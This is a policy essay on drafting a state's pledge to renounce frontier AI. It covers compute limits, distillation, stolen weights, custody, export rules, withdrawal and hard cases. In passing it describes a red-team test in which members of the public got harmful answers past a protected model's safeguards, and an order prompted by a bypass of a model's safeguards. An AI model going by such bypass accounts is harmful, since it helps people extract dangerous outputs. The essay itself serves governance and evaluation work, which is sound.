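The value of the exemption also depends on which models a few companies decide to publish. If every frontier developer stopped training, no stronger open models would appear, and the exemption would cover a fixed set of models. If only the developers of closed models paused, open models could catch up within months, and the renouncing state could lawfully hold the best model in the world.

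Drafters could limit this by exempting only models published before the state signed and letting a technical body add later releases. Ministries and large companies would probably obey such a list, but hobbyists might not, and the government would have little chance of catching them. A duty not to publish frontier weights seems more useful because it applies before the copies exist, and governments can do very little after publication. The law firm Paul, Weiss, commenting on American action against two Anthropic models, warned that restrictions imposed after a release won't always work, particularly for open models.

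If the treaty exempted all published weights, a thief could make a stolen model lawful to possess by posting it online. The exemption should therefore cover only weights that the developer has published or allowed others to publish. A government still couldn't stop its citizens from downloading a leaked model, but it could keep its own agencies from using one.

### How small a frontier model is

At one byte per weight, the Mistral Large 4 file takes up about 1.05 terabytes, so it fits on a single 2-terabyte laptop drive. Holding the weights in memory takes 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, because 13 would hold only 1,040 gigabytes. The last column assumes a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have.

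| Format | File size | H100s needed to hold it | Time to send a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.1 TB | 27 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 8-bit | 1.05 TB | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 4-bit | 610 GB | 8 | 1 hour 21 minutes |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are working on. The 8-bit version leaves 70 gigabytes for this on 14 chips and 230 on 16. Both clusters are within the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, so a state could run the model without inspectors.

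Sixteen chips averaging a tenth of their full speed would produce about 1.3 billion tokens a day at 104 billion FLOP per token. This estimate assumes a low speed because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. The daily output would be enough to give 130,000 people 10,000 tokens each, which is far more than a small team of attackers would need.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

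Suppose a country has five million drives large enough to hold a frontier model's weights, and one of them holds a stolen copy. If inspectors examine 50,000 drives at random, they have a 1% chance of examining the right one. Tip-offs would improve the odds, but even a search of every drive wouldn't prove that the state has no copy left. An encrypted file looks like random data, so an inspector could look at the weights without recognising them, and a copy might also be in another country. Searching every drive would also expose the private files of nearly everyone in the state.

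A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the holder has erased its copies of the weights. Inspectors can go further by filling a particular drive with fresh random data, which can't be compressed, and later asking for randomly chosen parts of it back. If the answers are correct and the drive had no connection to other storage, this is good evidence that the drive no longer holds the weights, because the random data left no room for them. The test can't show whether somebody copied the weights elsewhere beforehand.

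The holder's access logs might show that someone copied the weights, but the holder usually controls the logs, and an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to alter the logs. Inspectors could control the logs from the start if the weights had only ever been on supervised servers. They can't reconstruct the access history of weights that a state stole or downloaded years ago.

Deletion is still worth requiring because it leaves fewer copies to steal. A signed certificate of deletion is also a specific claim that inspectors can disprove. If they later find the model on a government computer, the state has made a false declaration, and other states don't have to establish when or why it acquired the file. The NPT's duty to account for nuclear material has the same advantage.

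### What other states can observe

Using a model is easier to detect than possessing its weights, though the hardware can still be hard to spot. A service that gave ten million people 10,000 tokens each per day would need about 1,200 H100-equivalents on the assumptions above. These would draw around 1.2 megawatts, and the satellite program that Koopmanschap and Barten describe missed sites of about that size. But a service with that many users couldn't be kept secret, and inspectors could open an account and compare the model's answers with those of the suspected original.

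An intelligence agency using a stolen model on 16 chips offers no such opportunity. This is also the more worrying case, because a state can do serious damage with a model that only a few specialists use.

Stealing model weights can leave evidence on the developer's network. The thief has to move about a terabyte out of that protected network, which may set off an alarm, and the developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves. If investigators find an intrusion, they may be able to trace it to a government, but that government can deny involvement and the accuser may be unwilling to reveal its intelligence sources. Even good proof of the theft doesn't show who has the weights now.

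There is little public evidence on how well developers protect their weights. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, examined what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers. It concluded that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investment starting immediately. But a negotiator can't judge from that report how secure a laboratory is in late 2026. The security scare that led Washington to restrict two Anthropic models in June concerned a way around the models' safeguards, which can fail even when the weights are secure. Other states therefore can't assume that stealing weights is either easy or impossible. They would have good reason to ask frontier developers for independent security audits before relying on a renouncing state's promise not to steal them.

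Whistleblowers may be the best source on a secret copy, because they don't need to detect it from outside. Scher and colleagues rely on them to help find undeclared chips and prohibited research. A report becomes more likely as more people know about the copy. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10% if five people know and about 98% if 200 know. A state needs very few people to keep a copy in a safe, but more to use the model widely.

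### The American rule on exporting weights

The United States has written export controls on weights but never enforced them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced closed weights to anyone in any country. The bureau worried that thieves could copy exported weights and send them anywhere instantly, and it saw some risk even when the recipient was an approved company in an allied country.

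The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied only to closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, which could export these weights to any country not under an arms embargo. The rule also told cloud companies to treat certain foreign requests for help in training a covered model as a warning sign. This matters for a possession clause because a customer can obtain weights by training a model in someone else's data centre.

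ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the exemption for published models also freed closed weights from control if the model's training had used fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. If that published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would be free to export, even though the rule's basic threshold was 10^26. The reasoning is understandable, since withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download one just as good. But compute is only a rough guide to quality, so one wastefully trained open model could release much better closed models from control. If a pledge used this wording, a single company could loosen every state's promise by publishing one model.

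*The Open Weight Paradox*, a critique on LessWrong, called the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. It put the threshold at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. If so, the rule covered no model that existed when the bureau wrote it. The rule would almost certainly not have covered Mistral Large 4 even if Mistral had kept the model closed. With 52 billion active weights, it would have needed about 320 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times as many as Apertus was trained on.

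Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect, though officials were acting as if it were not. The government formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this also removed the control on weights. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the replacement deals with remote use of computing power by companies based in China and certain other countries.

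Treaty drafters can therefore borrow wording from the January 2025 rule, but they can't learn from it how that wording works in practice. The rule also shows why a renouncing state's partners should check what its officials do, because for eighteen months anyone who read only the American regulations would have wrongly thought that the country was controlling exports of weights.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

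The 2025 rule left customers free to use closed models over the internet, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person. The department treated remote access as a form of release, so the requirement also covered foreigners who only typed questions into the models. The order applied to transfers of the models as well as their use, but Anthropic's customers had never held the weights, so in practice they lost use of the models and had nothing to delete.

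Anthropic said the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

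The order's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A pledge can avoid this dispute by stating whether "use" includes using a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

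A clear advantage of restricting use is that a developer can switch off access while it has the only authorised control over the weights, as Anthropic did. Mistral could not have done the same for downloaded copies of Large 4. The disadvantage is that customers who had done nothing wrong also lost the service.

### Hosted access

The simplest substitute for a possession ban is to let the renouncing state use frontier models without holding them. The developer keeps the weights, while ministries, hospitals and companies send questions over the internet. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts. Customers could still use the answers to train their own models, so a pledge would also need the limits on distillation.

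The main problem for the state is dependence on foreign models. Brookings uses the June order to argue that a dependent country can remain formally sovereign while losing practical control over systems central to its defence, health care and industry. A ban on possessing weights would increase this dependence by taking away the open models that Brookings recommends as a fallback. Some ministries would also refuse to send confidential records to a foreign company, whatever it promised.

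A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring the supplier's government to give, for example, ninety days' notice before cutting off a state that inspectors had found compliant. Governments may refuse, since the United States acted in June because it saw an urgent threat, and it would probably want to be able to act as quickly again. The state could also ask for access to models from two or more countries, so that no single government could cut it off completely.

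### Custody at supervised sites

A state could instead host a model on its own territory without controlling the weights. The developer would send an encrypted copy to a sealed group of servers. Inspectors would guard the site and hold the keys jointly with the developer or an international body. Local users would query the model without their data leaving the country.

The 2025 export rule took a modest step toward this by attaching security conditions to the storage of advanced American weights abroad. In a nuclear precedent, the United States keeps bombs at bases in several NATO countries and argues that this is compatible with the NPT because American forces control them. Other states have disputed that reading, which suggests that a pledge should define "control" over weights precisely. The test might be whether the state could copy or move the weights without somebody else's consent.

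Inspectors could slow any attempt to send a frontier model's weights out of a cluster by capping its outgoing traffic, because the weights, though easy to hide, are much larger than a day's text output. A cluster producing 1.3 billion tokens a day sends out about 5.2 gigabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token. With a daily cap of that size, sending out the 1.05-terabyte file would take about 200 days, even if no ordinary answers were using the connection, and the 610-gigabyte version would take nearly four months. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice, though they would also have to make sure that nobody carried the weights out on a drive.

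Custody would suit hospitals and power grids better than students and small firms, who need cheap access from anywhere. It also depends on the host government respecting the arrangement. Soldiers could seize the building, and the weights must be readable inside the chips while the model runs. Better hardware might keep even a determined government from extracting them, but negotiators shouldn't count on this without independent testing. Inference-only chips would at least make it harder to retrain any weights the soldiers took.

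### Duties about theft

A pledge can also drop the general ban on possession and regulate only stolen weights. This would leave students and hospitals alone, and no government would have to search its citizens' drives. The wording might be:

> The state will not steal the weights of a frontier model, or direct, pay or help anyone else to do so. If it learns that anyone in its jurisdiction holds a stolen copy, it will tell inspectors within seven days, secure the copy and destroy it after they have examined it. It will not run, retrain or pass on the copy.

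The duty not to steal applies from the first attempted intrusion. The duty to report covers a copy that a state receives without seeking it. If the state doesn't report the copy, other states may be able to prove a breach with one leaked email showing that officials knew about it. The seven-day reporting deadline is a guess. It should give an agency enough time to work out what it has, but a month would be too long because a terabyte can be sent across the world in an afternoon.

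A state that promptly reports receiving the weights should face no penalty for having received them, since a penalty would give it a reason to keep quiet. Even without a penalty, an intelligence service might keep a working frontier model despite the risk to its government's reputation, and inspectors would probably never learn of some of these copies. But a developer could learn from even one report that its security had failed, and could then fix the weakness before the thief tried to steal its next model.

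## Combining the clauses and testing them on hard cases

A rule against stealing weights does nothing about a new training run, and a compute limit does nothing about a stolen file. A usable pledge therefore needs several clauses, and they have to fit together. An illustrative pledge, with example numbers, could read:

> **Clause 1, purpose.** The state will not develop frontier AI, help others develop it, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do either. Below, "no one" covers the state and everyone in its jurisdiction. **Clause 2, compute.** No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, counting all operations used to set or change its weights or those of any model it derives from. **Clause 3, derived models.** A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Modifications to frontier models may not use more than 10^22 FLOP in all, including the compute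 used to generate text for them. Without inspectors' consent, no one may collect more than 1 billion tokens a year of a frontier model's outputs to train a general-purpose model. **Clause 4, weights.** No one may steal the weights of a frontier model, or run, retrain or pass on a stolen copy. If the state learns of a stolen copy in its jurisdiction, it will report it within seven days and destroy it once inspectors have examined it. **Clause 5, exceptions.** Anyone may run a lawfully obtained model. Inspectors may approve training above these limits for a safety test or for a model that can do only a narrow task, and will publish each approval. **Clause 6, changes.** A technical body may change the numbers in clauses 2 and 3.

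Clause 1 would be too vague on its own, but it gives other states grounds to object when somebody finds a way around the numerical limits. The matching article by Scher and colleagues goes further, prohibiting anything that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. According to MIRI, signatories must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries that haven't signed. For a small state with a busy port, that could mean letting other countries intercept cargo. The illustrative pledge omits this duty because that duty has little to do with what the state itself gives up.

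Clause 2 gives developers a numerical limit they can check before they start. Clause 3 covers what people do with a model that somebody else trained, and clause 4 covers stolen files, which involve no training. No clause treats a test score as a breach, but inspectors would use tests to decide whether a model is narrow enough for an exception.

Exceptions need to be specific. The MIRI draft would let its technical body presume approval for classes of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which saves time but makes it harder to notice a dangerous project within an approved class. Clause 5 uses a criterion inspectors can test, and publication lets other states see whether the exceptions are growing. A new national language model the size of Apertus 70B wouldn't qualify because it would be general-purpose. A state that wants one should negotiate for it by name before signing rather than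 rely on a vague research exception.

### Whether to restrict research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research to keep better methods from weakening the compute limit: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limit, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

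Article VIII covers a training method if it would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. A division of the technical body would interpret these adverbs and decide which restricted research a state must monitor and which it must prohibit. Every member would have a representative in that division, though the United States and China could veto changes. Once the division prohibited a topic, a state could not let anyone fund, host, publish or teach it, so a graduate course on efficient training could become illegal from one term to the next.

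The article also doesn't quite match what Scher and colleagues intended. It names improvements to training methods, while their commentary says the prohibition should include advances in inference algorithms. If a researcher made a finished model much better by giving it new tools, without improving a training method, a government would have to rely on the general phrase about materially advancing towards superintelligence to prohibit this.

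Inspectors would have to interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. In a small state, inspectors might get to know most of the obvious experts, but they could easily miss a mathematician in another department who has a good idea.

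Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. A 1979 court case might have settled whether this violated the right to free speech, but the government dropped it. A renouncing state whose constitution protects academic freedom would face a similar dispute. A gentler precedent is an international centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Both examples come from Scher and colleagues, who caution that a precedent shows a measure is feasible but doesn't show it will work.

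The draft's whitelist of techniques for training above 10^22 FLOP is easier to check, because inspectors would see an unfamiliar method in the training code, and its presence would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. The whitelist wouldn't cover small experiments, where much of this research takes place. It could also delay harmless work, because the draft's definition of AI methods includes ways of splitting text into tokens. A team that found a better way to split text in a neglected language would need approval before using it in a run above the threshold.

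*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies uses of chips, not ideas. Under the proposal, each AI company would log every job, including who ran it, on what hardware and with what data. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish how much compute went to each, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the results. A job would count as capabilities work if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, filtering training data, and running a model to help with either. In one of the paper's examples, capabilities work takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

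Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, but they don't think this matters much as long as nobody can use the remaining compute to gain a lot of capability. Such a broad test is tolerable when a job only uses up part of a company's allowance. It would be far too strict for a prohibition, because even a hospital could violate it by removing duplicate records from its training data, which might improve its model slightly.

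A pledge would also need more accurate measurements than a company's slowdown would. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all computation, a country with 5,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed could hide 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year, enough for three training runs at the limit. Another of their main worries is computing done outside the audited company. Logs would also not include ideas that researchers worked out on paper.

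For a single renouncing state, a broad ban on research probably isn't worth its cost. If the leading countries continued their own research, their methods would weaken the limit anyway. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese laboratories already use efficiency improvements that American ones have proven, and that researchers can read about promising techniques in blog posts. A ban would make more sense if the leading countries accepted it too, because prohibited research could otherwise move to the renouncing state. Until then, the pledge could adopt only the part that inspectors can check:

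> **Clause 7, methods.** Training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a list that the technical body publishes. Developers will show inspectors the code before training starts.

### Who may change the numbers

The MIRI draft gives small states little influence over later changes. The Executive Council controls the numbers and can also change the articles as soon as its members agree. Member states outside the council receive the proposed text with an explanation. They can send recommendations, which the council may reject, and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues want only a few states to control revisions so that the agreement can adapt quickly. A revision would therefore bind a renouncing state that opposed it, unless that state withdrew.

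Under ordinary treaty law, an amendment doesn't bind a party that rejects it unless the treaty provides otherwise. Treaties often make exceptions for technical details. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allows a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them.

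If a renouncing state could reject every reduction, its compute limit might stay at 10^24 FLOP while the permitted models became steadily more capable. If it couldn't reject any, other states could lower the limit until it prohibited ordinary software. A reasonable compromise is for the state to agree in advance to a range. It could accept reductions by up to a factor of 3 a year, which matches the older estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. After five such reductions the limit would be about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in about a week. The range therefore also needs a minimum:

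> **Clause 6, changes (revised).** A technical body in which every member state has a vote may change the numbers in clauses 2 and 3 once a year, after publishing the measurements behind the change. A change binds the state after 90 days, even if the state voted against it. Without the state's consent, no number may fall by more than a factor of 3 in a year, and the limit in clause 2 may not fall below 10^22 FLOP. In an emergency the body may make a larger cut, which lapses after 30 days.

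This protects the renouncing state but somewhat disadvantages everyone else. If algorithms improved faster than threefold a year, the other members would have to persuade the state to accept a bigger cut. Raising a limit could also endanger them, so it should require a larger majority than lowering one.

### How the pledge ends

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The MIRI draft has no end date, because Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades.

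It is hard to write conditions that developers can satisfy only by making AI safer. Finke describes a private test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test was open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that depended on the private test would have raised its limit too early. A condition based on the absence of AI accidents could keep the limit in place too long, since somebody who wanted to keep it could deliberately cause an accident.

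A fixed end date also gives states and companies time to prepare for the pledge's expiry. Finke warns that developers who don't expect a renewal could use that time to get ready for a bigger effort. A renouncing state could lawfully spend the last year buying chips and collecting data. With 5,000 H100-equivalents, it could then complete a 10^24 FLOP run within six days of the pledge ending. Automatic renewal would reduce this risk because the restrictions would continue unless the state gave notice.

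Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months. Finke has in mind a leading state threatened by an outsider, and wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no such outsider existed. Scher and colleagues want enough time to make sure that a departing state can't build superintelligence. The longer period seems better for a renouncing state, which has no lead to defend.

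Leaving out the withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep a state in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties didn't foresee. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members. An explicit clause doesn't prevent every dispute either. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise it.

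The length of the notice period matters less than what the state still has at the end of it. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. This applies even to chips the state bought before joining. Replacing 5,000 H100s would cost about $156 million at 2025 prices, so a government might hesitate to put its national computing centre under such a rule. The draft also requires the state to show that it couldn't deploy dangerous AI after leaving, but the specific measures cover only hardware, not copies of model weights.

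A fairer rule would depend on how the state got each item. The state could return chips the coalition had supplied, and sell its own chips or keep them under inspection. A foreign developer could end access to hosted models, and inspectors could remove models in custody. The state could keep models it had lawfully trained, since they would be within the limit. It could also keep published weights, because nobody could reliably get them back.

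> **Clause 8, term and withdrawal.** The pledge lasts five years and renews for two years at a time unless the state gives twelve months' notice. The state may withdraw earlier, with the same notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it will return all chips and closed weights it received under the pledge. It will sell its other clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to a member state or keep them under inspection, and this duty continues after it leaves.

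A government that has decided to leave might ignore this duty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as placing important hardware in a third country or using chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. The coalition could also keep chips at a site abroad and lease them to the renouncing state, so that ending the lease would not require collecting the chips.

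### Five hard cases

The table applies each of the four definitions in its simplest form, without the improvements in the illustrative pledge. The compute limit is 10^24 FLOP for a single training run, and a frontier model is one trained with more than that. The existing model in the hospital's and the firm's cases is Mistral Large 4, whose training very probably exceeded the limit.

| Case | Compute limit | Capability limit | Ban on fine-tuning and distillation | Limit on holding weights | Who could detect it |
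|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains three models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, then averages their weights | No breach | Breach if the result scores above Y | No breach | Breach only if the result counts as a frontier model | Inspectors could see the training, but probably not the averaging |
| A hospital group fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20 billion tokens, using 6 × 10^21 FLOP | No breach | Breach if the result scores above Y | Breach | Breach, even before fine-tuning | The group's computing provider, or inspectors at a monitored site |
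| A ministry trains a small model on purchased outputs | No breach | Breach if the result scores above Y | Breach | No breach | The company that sold the outputs |
| An agency stores stolen weights without using them | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach | A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service |
| A firm runs an existing model on 5,000 chips | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if the firm holds the weights | Inspectors, the electricity supplier or customers |

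None of these cases breaches a simple compute limit. The limit on holding weights produces the most breaches, but it also prohibits the hospital's work. The illustrative pledge does better, although each case reveals a mistake or an omission in it.

**The averaged model.** Averaging three models takes only a few operations per weight, so an ordinary server can do it. Clause 2 counts the compute used to make all three, which brings the total to as much as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But clause 2 forbids only training such a model, and the laboratory could argue that averaging isn't training.

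The clause could also count the same work more than once. Averaging usually works well only when the models started from the same pre-trained weights. If the shared pre-training took 8 × 10^23 FLOP and each model then received another 10^23, the real total is 1.1 × 10^24. This is still a breach, but a slightly smaller pre-training run would have made the average lawful. The revised clause should cover averaging and count shared work once:

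> **Clause 2, compute (revised).** No one may produce a model, by training or by combining other models, if more than 10^24 FLOP went into its weights. The total includes the training of every model that the new model derives from, with each operation counted once.

The laboratory could still keep the three models separate and combine their answers. This wouldn't create new weights, so it would count as ordinary inference under the pledge.

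**The hospital group.** Clause 3 appears to allow this project, since 6 × 10^21 FLOP is below the allowance of 10^22. But clause 2 also counts the compute that Mistral used, so clause 3 needs to override clause 2 here.

Another problem is that "in all" applies the limit to the total of every modification in the country. If a second hospital group did the same thing, the total would be 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the state would be in breach. The limit should instead apply separately to each modified model, counting the modifications made to the versions it came from. A developer then couldn't avoid the limit by making many small changes in a row, and unrelated hospitals wouldn't use up one another's allowance.

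If the hospital updated the modified model the next year by training it on another 20 billion tokens, it would exceed the limit, though it could start again from Mistral's original weights. Under the revised clause 6, the technical body could cut the allowance to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would make even a single project of this size unlawful. The body should therefore need the state's agreement to lower this allowance.

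**The ministry.** Suppose the ministry buys 2 billion tokens of answers and trains an 8-billion-weight model on them for one pass. This takes about 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason.

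Clause 3 requires the ministry to get consent if it collects more than 1 billion tokens in a year. The ministry could avoid this by buying the tokens from a broker and arguing that the broker collected them, or by spreading the purchases over two years. Counting the tokens used to train each model instead would prevent both, if ministries keep their bills and training data for inspectors. An experiment as small as *s1* would still be well within the limit.

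The definition of a frontier model is also too narrow, because it leaves out capable student models trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP. To fix this, the technical body could add models to a list if they did well in tests:

> **Clause 3, derived models (revised).** A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose weights took more than 10^24 FLOP to produce, or one that the technical body has listed because of its test results. No one may use more than 10^22 FLOP to modify a frontier model, or have someone else do so, including the compute used to generate text for the modification. This limit applies to the combined compute of all modifications that people in the state's jurisdiction have made or ordered to that model and the versions it came from. Clause 2 does not apply to modifications within this limit, which may be lowered only with the state's consent. No one may train a general-purpose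 model on more than 1 billion tokens of frontier models' outputs without inspectors' consent, whoever collected the outputs. Outputs that appear by chance in a general collection of web pages do not count.

The ministry could also learn from the leaders without buying their answers. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. For example, the ministry could train on the same practice tasks or specialised data at lower cost. Clause 3 wouldn't apply if the ministry bought those tasks from a supplier. Prohibiting that would also restrict many ordinary ways of learning.

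The agency hasn't trained or modified anything, so only a rule about weights can apply. Clause 4 covers the theft if the agency carried it out after the pledge took effect. If the theft happened earlier, or someone else carried it out, the agency still has to report the copy of the weights. But it may have known about the copy for years before it had to report it, so the seven-day period has no clear starting point. The foreign ministry might also claim that the state didn't know about the copy because the agency had kept it secret.

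> **Clause 4, weights (addition).** The seven days begin when any public official learns of the copy or when the pledge takes effect, whichever is later. The duty applies whether or not anyone has used the copy, and it covers encrypted and incomplete copies.

**The firm.** The firm's 5,000 H100-equivalents, running at a tenth of full speed, could generate about 410 billion tokens a day with Mistral Large 4. Clause 5 allows this, which seems right if the firm is serving ordinary customers. But the same chips could train a model to the limit in six days. The illustrative pledge doesn't require the firm to declare them, and satellites may miss a site this size.

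Inspectors would also want to know where the answers go. A developer could use them as training data, and this would count towards the limits in clause 3. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record whether a model's answers feed into training. In one of their examples, about 2% of a company's compute generates customer answers that it later uses this way. A similar duty would suit the firm:

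> **Clause 9, sites.** The state will declare every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, counting linked chips together, and admit inspectors. Operators will log each job and record whether its outputs are used to train a model. Inspectors may check the logs against the chips.

Dean and Larsen also suggest describing a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that a company has classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of that compute were misclassified, the sample would have about a 79% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though somebody would still have to recognise it. The logs would omit conversation text for customers whose contracts don't allow the provider to keep it. Hospitals may well insist on such contracts, but so could a customer secretly collecting answers for training.
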